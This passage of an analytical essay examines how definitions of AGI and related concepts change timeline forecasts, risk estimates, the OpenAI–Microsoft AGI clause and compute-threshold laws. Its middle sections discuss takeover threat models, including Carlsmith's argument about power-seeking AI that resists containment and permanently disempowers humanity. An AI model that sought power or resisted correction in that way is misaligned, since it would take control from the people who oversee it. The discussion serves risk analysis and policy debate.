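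The institute corrected its report, and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the results, now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The researchers defended asking about the panel on the grounds that they can score the answers in 2030 and that they trust a panel's verdict more than any individual's. They also said the error had little effect on their main findings. These points are reasonable, but the answers still don't give the experts' own probabilities. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question, and others probably did too. titotal recommends asking people directly how likely each scenario is, then adding a question about the panel that the institute can score.

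LEAP's 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem because respondents give the probability that a majority will agree. However, a footnote in the institute's summary describes AGI as a system that beats "the top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile in the question.

### One set of beliefs, five dates

A hypothetical forecaster, Nadia, expects AI to do most desk work as well as a competent professional in 2028, and to beat top experts at virtually all desk work in 2030, but at 80 times the cost of human labour. She expects that cost to halve every year, reaching five times the human cost in 2034. In 2036, she expects a majority of an expert panel to accept that AGI exists, and by 2042 she expects robots to be able to do every physical job.

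Her colleague Ben expects the same events in the same order, but thinks that each will take twice as long, counting from 2026.

| What counts as AGI | Nadia's date | Ben's date |
|---|---|---|
| Most desk work, at a competent professional's level | 2028 | 2030 |
| Virtually all desk work, better than top experts | 2030 | 2034 |
| The same, at no more than five times human cost | 2034 | 2042 |
| Most of an expert panel agrees | 2036 | 2046 |
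| Every job, including physical ones | 2042 | 2058 |

Nadia can truthfully say that AGI will arrive in 2028, 2030, 2034, 2036 or 2042, depending on the definition, without changing her mind. If she uses the last definition and Ben uses the first, she will predict AGI in 2042 and he will predict it in 2030. A journalist would probably call Ben the bolder forecaster, although he expects slower progress than she does.

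LEAP's real answers show a similar effect. In the 2026 survey, experts compared the impact AI would have by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would match that of electricity, a "technology of the century", a 24% chance that it would match that of agriculture, a "technology of the millennium", and an 11% chance that it would match that of the rise of humans. The last two add up to a 35% chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's. Yet the same panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists.

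The comparison is rough because the impact figures are averages and the AGI figures are medians, but the two forecasts can be consistent. AI would not meet LEAP's definition of AGI if it still lagged behind good professionals in a single office occupation, but it could transform society without being able to do every job. On this panel's forecasts, something close to TAI may well come before AGI.

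### Errors that definitions don't explain

In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 specific tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Respondents expected it would take 22 years for AI to be able to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and 27 years, or until about 2050, for it to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. They expected a machine to be able to install the wiring in a new house by about 2040.

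AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Their median date for solving such a problem was about 2054, even later than before (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

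Different wording would not have made these forecasts accurate. Everyone knew which problems the question meant, and it didn't depend on cost, adoption or anyone's opinion about AGI. Asking for years instead of probabilities halved the forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but halving 27 years would still have given a date around 2037. LEAP's experts forecast a less demanding event, in which AI only had to "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize problem, and gave it a 60% chance by 2040.

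Forecasts about well-defined benchmarks had similar errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that LEAP's median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of them soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, the median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The time horizon reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before that survey closed.

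Forecasts of AI's economic effects have been more accurate than forecasts of its capabilities. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The track record is therefore a stronger reason to bring forward the forecast dates for AI capabilities than those for economic transformation.

The researchers surveyed in 2023 also misjudged which work would be hard for AI. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often named one in computing and mathematics.

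## How the concept chosen changes the estimated risk

Two researchers who report different risks from advanced AI may be describing different events, just as two forecasters with different dates for AGI may be. For any event D and any harm, the total probability of the harm is

P(harm) = P(harm | D) × P(D) + P(harm | not D) × P(not D)

D could be the arrival of AGI, superintelligence or anything else. Changing D moves probability between the two terms, but the total stays the same for anyone with consistent beliefs. Published estimates often leave out part of the sum. Some give only P(harm | D), the risk if the event happens, and others give only the first term, the probability that both the event and the harm occur.

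### A worked example

Suppose a researcher called Lena wants to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Lena considers five possibilities.

| What happens by 2070 | Probability | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither AGI nor transformation | 30% | 1% | 0.3% |
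| Specialised AI transforms society without AGI | 20% | 6% | 1.2% |
| AGI exists, but hardly anyone uses it | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| AGI transforms society without superintelligence | 20% | 10% | 2.0% |
| Superintelligence transforms society | 20% | 30% | 6.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 10.0% |

If every superintelligence also counts as an AGI, her beliefs imply these figures:

| Event D | P(D) | Risk if D happens | Risk from worlds with D | Risk from worlds without D |
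|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 50% | 17% | 8.5% | 1.5% |
| Superintelligence | 20% | 30% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Transformative AI | 60% | 15% | 9.2% | 0.8% |

Lena could report a risk of 17%, 30% or 15% without changing her beliefs. If she published the 30% and a colleague with identical beliefs published the 15%, she would seem twice as worried. The risk is highest if superintelligence happens, but worlds with superintelligence contribute less to the total than worlds with AGI or worlds with transformative AI, because both of those categories include the superintelligence worlds. A government deciding whether to allow superintelligence needs the 30%, while a foundation choosing between work on AI and work on pandemics needs the 10%.

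### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated one part of the total risk in unusual detail. He chose not to define the event as AGI, superintelligence or transformative AI, partly because he thought weaker systems could also be dangerous. He noted that people sometimes use "AGI" to mean little more than "the big AI thing". AI that disempowered everyone would certainly be transformative, but disempowerment was the result he wanted to forecast, so he needed to define its cause.

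Carlsmith asked instead about APS systems, which have three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

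This definition requires only an undemanding kind of agency. By Carlsmith's standard, the Go-playing program AlphaGo plans agentically, although it models nothing beyond the board and so lacks strategic awareness. An APS system can have goals that end with its current task, and it can consist of many smaller systems. The definition doesn't require speed, unipolarity or ability across a wide range of work.

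His argument has six premises, all about the period before 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
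| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put the risk at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He didn't regard either figure as precise, and trying low and high values for the premises gave him results from about 1% to 40%.

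Carlsmith's 5% is the probability that all six of his premises are true. On his numbers, the risk is about 8% if APS systems become feasible, and about 10% if there are also strong incentives to build them. AI has advanced much faster than most people expected in 2021. Someone who now considers feasibility almost certain would replace his 65% for that premise with 100%, which raises the total from 5% to 8% even if they think the systems are no more dangerous than he did.

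The estimate also leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, or goes wrong without seeking power. Lifland, who reviewed the report, put the risk as Carlsmith defined it at 30%, and the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35–40%, so the narrower definition omitted about 5 to 10 percentage points of the risk he estimated.

In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland also argues that listing the steps to catastrophe may bias people towards low estimates. He thinks they should also consider what it would take to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith restated his premises as ways of avoiding catastrophe and again got about 5%. But he deliberately kept his numbers consistent between the two versions, so this doesn't show what someone starting from the second version would have estimated.

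### If AI comes as services

If most AI takes the form of the bounded services that Drexler described, Carlsmith's second premise is the most likely to fail. His first could still be true, because developers might be able to build an APS system that nobody had much reason to want. Carlsmith allowed a 20% chance that the second premise was false, mainly because planning and strategic awareness might not be very useful, for instance if collections of specialised systems could do the same work without them. Someone who thought the second premise only 20% likely to be true, and accepted his other figures, would put the risk at 1.3%.

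But dividing work among specialised systems may not be enough to avoid creating an APS system. Carlsmith gives the example of replacing a chief executive with several systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would consider the plans legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. No single system has the goal of making the company money, but together they plan strategically to do so. Having people do some of the steps would reduce the danger only if they could really change the outcome, so it would not help to have a manager approve every plan without reading it.

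Services with short-lived goals might satisfy the first two premises but fail the third. If a system's only goal is to win today's contract negotiation, it has little reason to seek power next year, even if it plans very well and understands politics. The demand for agents in late 2026 supports Carlsmith's view that planning would be useful, but the third premise depends more on how long an agent's goals last, and the length of its tasks is a poor guide to that.

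### Catastrophe without a rogue AI

Other accounts of existential risk don't depend on an AI that seeks power. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligence abruptly causes a catastrophe, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots follow, and countries that no longer trust one another go to war, though each problem might have been manageable alone.

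Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. The world economy recovered from the pandemic, and people might eventually rebuild after a much worse disaster.

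*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives more reason to expect permanence. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaced people in most of these roles, companies and states would have less reason to look after them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could ignore its voters, and a company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that didn't. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

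Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. State support for everyone who had lost their job could meet their basic needs but leave them with less influence, because they would rely on the state when it no longer needed them. An estimate of catastrophic risk that includes only extinction would leave out relative disempowerment.

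AI that obeys its users could also help a few people take power from everyone else. Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that automated security forces would weaken this check on rulers. Preventing AI from seeking power in unintended ways wouldn't solve this problem and might make it worse, because a dictator would want perfectly obedient AI.

The choice of D determines which conditional probability includes each of these risks. Gradual disempowerment requires AI that outcompetes people at almost everything, so it belongs mainly in P(catastrophe | AGI). Kasirzadeh's scenario could happen with AI well short of AGI, so much of its risk belongs in P(catastrophe | not AGI). A dictatorship that used AI only for surveillance and policing could belong in either. Carlsmith's 5% includes these scenarios only if AI also seeks power in unintended ways.

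Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks both gradual accounts understate how much people would resist. He complains that they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the process. Such resistance has precedents. Carlsmith notes that several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and that people have largely avoided cloning humans. The complaint is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that countries which held back would fall behind.

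Jedlička also argues that the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause social upheaval. For example, a country might start a nuclear war by bombing a rival's data centres because it feared that the rival was about to build a superintelligence. An estimate of P(catastrophe | superintelligence) would leave this war out, because nobody would have built a superintelligence.

### Is power-seeking AI still the gravest danger?

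Someone can accept these other routes to catastrophe and still think that capable, power-seeking AI is the most dangerous. Carlsmith contrasts it with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist the cleanup. An AI that sought power would try to defeat efforts to contain it, perhaps with more skill than the people making them. When AI that doesn't seek power goes wrong, the power it already has limits the harm, and people have a better chance of noticing and correcting the problem.

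This is a good argument against treating every AI failure as equally threatening. It is less persuasive for gradual disempowerment, because the companies and officials who benefited would resist correction even if the AI did not. It doesn't apply to dictators, who work hard to stay in power. A superhuman opponent would probably be harder to remove than a human one, but a dictator might have superhuman advisers.

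Even if Carlsmith is right about which danger is gravest, that danger may not contribute most to the total risk. If power-seeking superintelligence had a 5% chance of arriving and then a 60% chance of causing catastrophe, it would contribute 3 percentage points. If gradual disempowerment had a 40% chance of starting and then a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, it would contribute 4 percentage points.

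### What AI researchers said about extinction in 2023

Grace and colleagues asked about extinction in several ways in their 2023 survey. Each respondent saw one of the first three questions below, and most also answered the fourth, which asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point.

| What respondents estimated | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 16.2% | 5% |
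| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 19.4% | 10% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
| Chance that the long-run impact of HLMI is extremely bad, such as human extinction | 9% | 5% |

The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% on the question about HLMI to 51% on the question about control.

Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet respondents' mean and median estimates for it were higher, as they were in 2022. Mentioning loss of control probably made extinction seem more likely by bringing a particular scenario to mind.

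The 9% is puzzling too, because it is lower than respondents' overall estimates. If they thought HLMI made extinction more likely, their estimates assuming HLMI should have been higher. This may be because the HLMI question asked respondents to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, whereas the other questions asked only about extinction or disempowerment.

The form of a question can have a far larger effect than this. Grace and colleagues describe an earlier study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events.

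Three of the medians in the table are 5%, the same as Carlsmith's original estimate, but these figures don't confirm one another because they estimate different risks. One is the chance of extinction or disempowerment at any time, another is the chance within 100 years, and the third assumes that HLMI exists. Carlsmith's figure covers only AI that seeks power in unintended ways before 2070.

### Do people disagree about definitions or about the danger?

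When Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities for Carlsmith's premises, they all worked from his definition of APS systems. Their overall estimates still ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (the AI safety researcher Nate Soares).

Thorstad and another reviewer, Ben Levinstein, both thought it 75% likely that APS systems would become feasible by 2070. But Levinstein put the overall risk at 12%, which is 600,000 times Thorstad's figure. Levinstein thought it 65% likely that avoiding unintended power-seeking would be much harder, while Thorstad put the chance at 0.1%. Thorstad wanted a clearer account of agentic planning, so the two may have read the definition somewhat differently, but that could hardly explain most of the gap.

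In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion would narrow the disagreement between 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Rosenberg (2025) reports in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* that neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds, but they expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

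Both groups put the chance of AI outperforming people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%, so with that as D, almost all of their disagreement was about P(catastrophe | D). The disagreement could look quite different with transformative AI as D. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the median superforecaster in a 2022 tournament gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070, whereas Cotra's model gave it more than 65%. People like the sceptics would therefore disagree with Cotra about P(D) itself.

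Unlike changing D, changing the harm or the deadline changes the total itself. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. When the institute asked about that period, and counted major population decline and very low well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics' median was 30%, which is 250 times their figure for existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median was 40%, a third higher than the sceptics', whereas their estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'.

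Results from the 2022 tournament show a smaller effect of the same kind. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the median forecasts of experts and superforecasters for disasters from any cause by 2100. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 9%. For extinction, the estimates were 6% and 1%. The experts' estimate was therefore about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe, but six times theirs for extinction.

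People who accept the same definition of AGI may still picture different things. A more recent survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. The experts fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. This suggests that assumptions about agency matter even when the definition doesn't mention it. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, and the paper concludes that explaining these ideas would help. It may, but the survey doesn't show that learning them would make anyone more concerned, because people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety.

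## Contracts and laws that turn on a definition

When a contract or law uses a term like AGI, how the term is defined can determine who gets paid or who has to report to a regulator. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2019 that the arrival of AGI would have legal consequences, changed the test for it twice, and stopped relying on it in April 2026. Most legislatures have avoided the term and regulate models by things officials can measure, such as the computing power used to train them.

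### OpenAI decides, and Microsoft loses its rights

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI reached AGI. The contract became public through the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which is almost exactly the wording of OpenAI's charter.

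The clause suited OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefited everyone. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about it at the time, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. If the executives expected the condition never to be met, they had little reason to spend weeks negotiating its wording.

As AI improved, the clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration based on one high-performing model (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*). The charter's wording would have done little to settle the dispute, because OpenAI's lawyers could have measured "most" work by wages and Microsoft's by hours. OpenAI could also use the possibility of a declaration as leverage in negotiations.

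### A profit test, then a panel

The companies' 2023 agreement made it harder to declare AGI early. The Information reported in December 2024, in a passage Willison quotes, that under the agreement OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this profit requirement as an addition to the requirement that AI outperform people, so a very profitable but narrow product would not have been enough.

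The $100 billion came from a cap that OpenAI had placed on its investors' returns. GeekWire, a technology news site, found a 2019 email in which Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". With AGI tied to the cap, OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights by pointing to a test score. A system now had to have earning power as well as ability, so one whose cures were given away might never have qualified, however capable it was.

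The profit test was still open to argument, because a system can have the ability to generate profits before it has earned any. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, but it could have used a forecast of $100 billion in profits to argue that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft could have disputed this with a lower forecast. A test based on whether investors had received the money would have been easier to check.

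In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Less would depend on the panel's decision than under the earlier terms, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. But Microsoft's exclusive rights would last only until AGI, and OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end with that verification or in 2030, whichever came first.

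Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at about 20%. If that revenue were $50 billion a year, Microsoft would receive about $10 billion for each year without a verified AGI.

Nolan considers the panel a win for Microsoft, since OpenAI could no longer act alone. But OpenAI still controlled the timing, because the panel had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI. Both companies also had a strong interest in who sat on the panel and how its members interpreted the definition. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the companies had not named the members or disclosed the criteria. Like LEAP's forecasters, anyone estimating OpenAI's future income therefore had to predict a panel's opinion as well as the technology.

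The two chief executives publicly applied very different standards for AGI. Reuters reports that Sam Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that it hadn't changed the world much. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had dismissed claims to have reached AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark would be the world economy growing at 10%. OpenAI could have asked the panel for a verdict immediately under Altman's standard, but only after global growth had more than tripled under Nadella's.

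The October agreement also included a rule that didn't depend on anyone recognising AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute thresholds. The companies chose compute because they needed a measurable limit that they could apply while a model was still in training.

### Why a date replaced the clause

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026).

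Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI dropped both. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Field (2026) points out in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* that there was no longer a panel, and that OpenAI might never have to announce that it had reached AGI.

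The advantage of a fixed date is that neither company can move it by arguing about what AGI means. This mattered more as AGI came to seem closer and OpenAI reportedly prepared to sell shares to the public, because investors would want to know whether a fifth of its revenue would still be going to Microsoft in two years. The date protected Microsoft's payments from a declaration of AGI, and the cap limited what OpenAI would owe.

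The companies were trading other things too, so the problems with the definition can't fully explain the change. OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, quotes the analyst Wes Miller, who saw the deal partly as an acknowledgement that neither company was clearly in the lead any more. Exclusive access to OpenAI's models would be worth less to Microsoft if rivals had equally good models.

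Other industries have replaced vague conditions with ones that are easier to observe. Reuters gives the example of catastrophe bonds, whose investors cover an insurer's losses after a disaster. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what one bond covered. Payouts on newer bonds often depend on measurements such as the wind speed at a particular place. Similarly, a company that buys the maker of an experimental drug may promise to pay more if the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug by a certain date.

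These conditions are clearer but can miss what the parties care about. A slow-moving storm could flood a city without reaching the required wind speed, leaving the insurer with huge losses and no payout. A date is better for scheduling payments but misses even more, because it has no connection with AGI. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2027, Microsoft will keep its licence for about five more years, so an investor will have commercial rights to AGI, which the 2019 clause was meant to prevent.

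It is unclear whether OpenAI's 2026 deal with Amazon included a condition about AGI. According to GeekWire, Amazon invested $15 billion at the start and committed another $35 billion, which it would have to pay if OpenAI went public or reached a milestone that the public filing did not disclose. Some journalists guessed that the milestone was AGI, but Altman told CNBC that "we're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) reports that Amazon had paid the full amount by August, although OpenAI had not gone public. The payment doesn't show that OpenAI reached the milestone, because Amazon could also buy the shares whenever it liked, according to the filing quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026).

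### Why most laws avoid AGI

A safety law that applied only to AGI would have the same problems as the Microsoft contract, and it would bind companies that had never agreed to its wording. Developers need to know in advance whether a law applies to them. Regulators need to act before harm occurs, but they might need years of employment data to show that a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In the meantime, a developer could deny in court that it had built AGI while claiming the opposite to investors.

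These problems matter less when no penalty depends on the term. For instance, the annual defence law that the US Congress passed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a committee to consider advanced AI, including AGI. The committee can do useful work without deciding exactly which systems count as AGI.

Laws that impose duties on developers mostly use proxies. The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This resembles a definition of AGI based on generality, without any comparison with people. Developers have additional obligations if their general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and the act presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

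California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a higher compute threshold and add a revenue threshold. Both laws cover "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations and place their main duties on large developers.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developer's annual revenue | No minimum | Over $500 million for the main duties | Over $500 million |
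| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Duties apply from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, follows the same general approach. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

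### One model under three laws

A common estimate of the computing power needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into making a prediction, and about four go into working out how to adjust the parameters.

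Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, is a similar real case. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it.

The imaginary model's computing power is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but only 36% of California's and New York's. The company would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks and meet the EU's obligations for systemic risk, but the model would not count as a frontier model in California or New York.

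The EU's threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk, so a company can argue that its model poses no such risk despite the computing power used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has similar capabilities or impact to those above it. In the two states, the threshold is part of the definition, so a model below it isn't a frontier model however capable it is.

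The company could cross the states' threshold by training the same model on about 42 trillion tokens. It could also cross the threshold after the original training run, because California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Another 7 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.06 × 10^26.

A different design could put the model below all three thresholds. Many models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the active ones. If a tenth of the 400 billion parameters were active, training would take about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. The model would probably be less capable than one that used all its parameters, but not ten times less capable.

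### What training compute misses

Training compute is a poor guide to the abilities of distilled models. Developers make these by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so that it learns some of what the larger model can do at a fraction of the cost. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the EU's threshold. New York's legislature tried to deal with this in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing power. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's.

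Training compute also leaves out how people use a model. A company can let a model reason for an hour instead of a minute, or have it attempt a problem a thousand times and keep the best answer. The software around a model can also make a big difference without adding to the training compute, as it did to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. A thousand copies working as a team may be able to do far more than one, but they count as a single model under a compute threshold.

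The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally to speed up its own AI research for months before most of the act's obligations applied. California's law goes further by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state's emergency services office.

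A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. If better methods halve each year the computing power needed for a given ability, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to reach in 2026 will take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029. Dangerous models could fall below California's threshold, and growing budgets could push many harmless ones above it. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation. In California, a state agency will recommend updates each year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

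### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter for models that need closer examination. Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. An inspector can check the estimate against the number of chips the developer used and how long they ran. A high threshold also exempts universities and most start-ups, which can't afford such large training runs.

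Wrongly catching a harmless model is much more serious under a law that bans models above the threshold than under one that requires testing and a published report, which take the developer some time and money. Missing a dangerous model is a problem under either law, which is a good reason to let regulators designate models individually, as the EU does.

Companies' own safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which track danger more directly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set the "High" threshold for biology at the ability to meaningfully help people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats. This threshold doesn't depend on a model's size, so a small distilled model could cross it even if a much larger one did not.

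But capability thresholds are harder to apply. To show that a model helps beginners create a biological threat, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who don't, on tasks that are safe enough to test. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress is also hard to apply, because METR's range of estimates for the speed-up included values above and below it. The companies also write these thresholds themselves, judge whether they have crossed them, and can revise them.

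California's law uses compute and revenue to determine which developers must publish a framework, and it requires the framework to explain how the developer uses capability thresholds to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The state can therefore decide whom to regulate using numbers that are easy to check, and the statute doesn't have to define every dangerous ability. However, a developer might choose thresholds that its models are unlikely to reach. Publication lets outsiders criticise that choice but doesn't force the developer to make a better one.

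### All AI becomes "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling US federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order didn't change the legal definition of AI. Since 2020, federal law has defined AI roughly as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A spam filter fits that definition, so the order's term covers it, although it isn't a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

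The order therefore imposed no duties under AI laws on companies that previously had none. The new name could still cause confusion. If a treaty prohibited developing superintelligence and an agency announced a plan to buy "Super Intelligence" for processing tax returns, the two documents would use nearly the same word for very different things.

A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, gives superintelligence its own definition. A system must meet three conditions, or be easy to modify so that it does:

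- It can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
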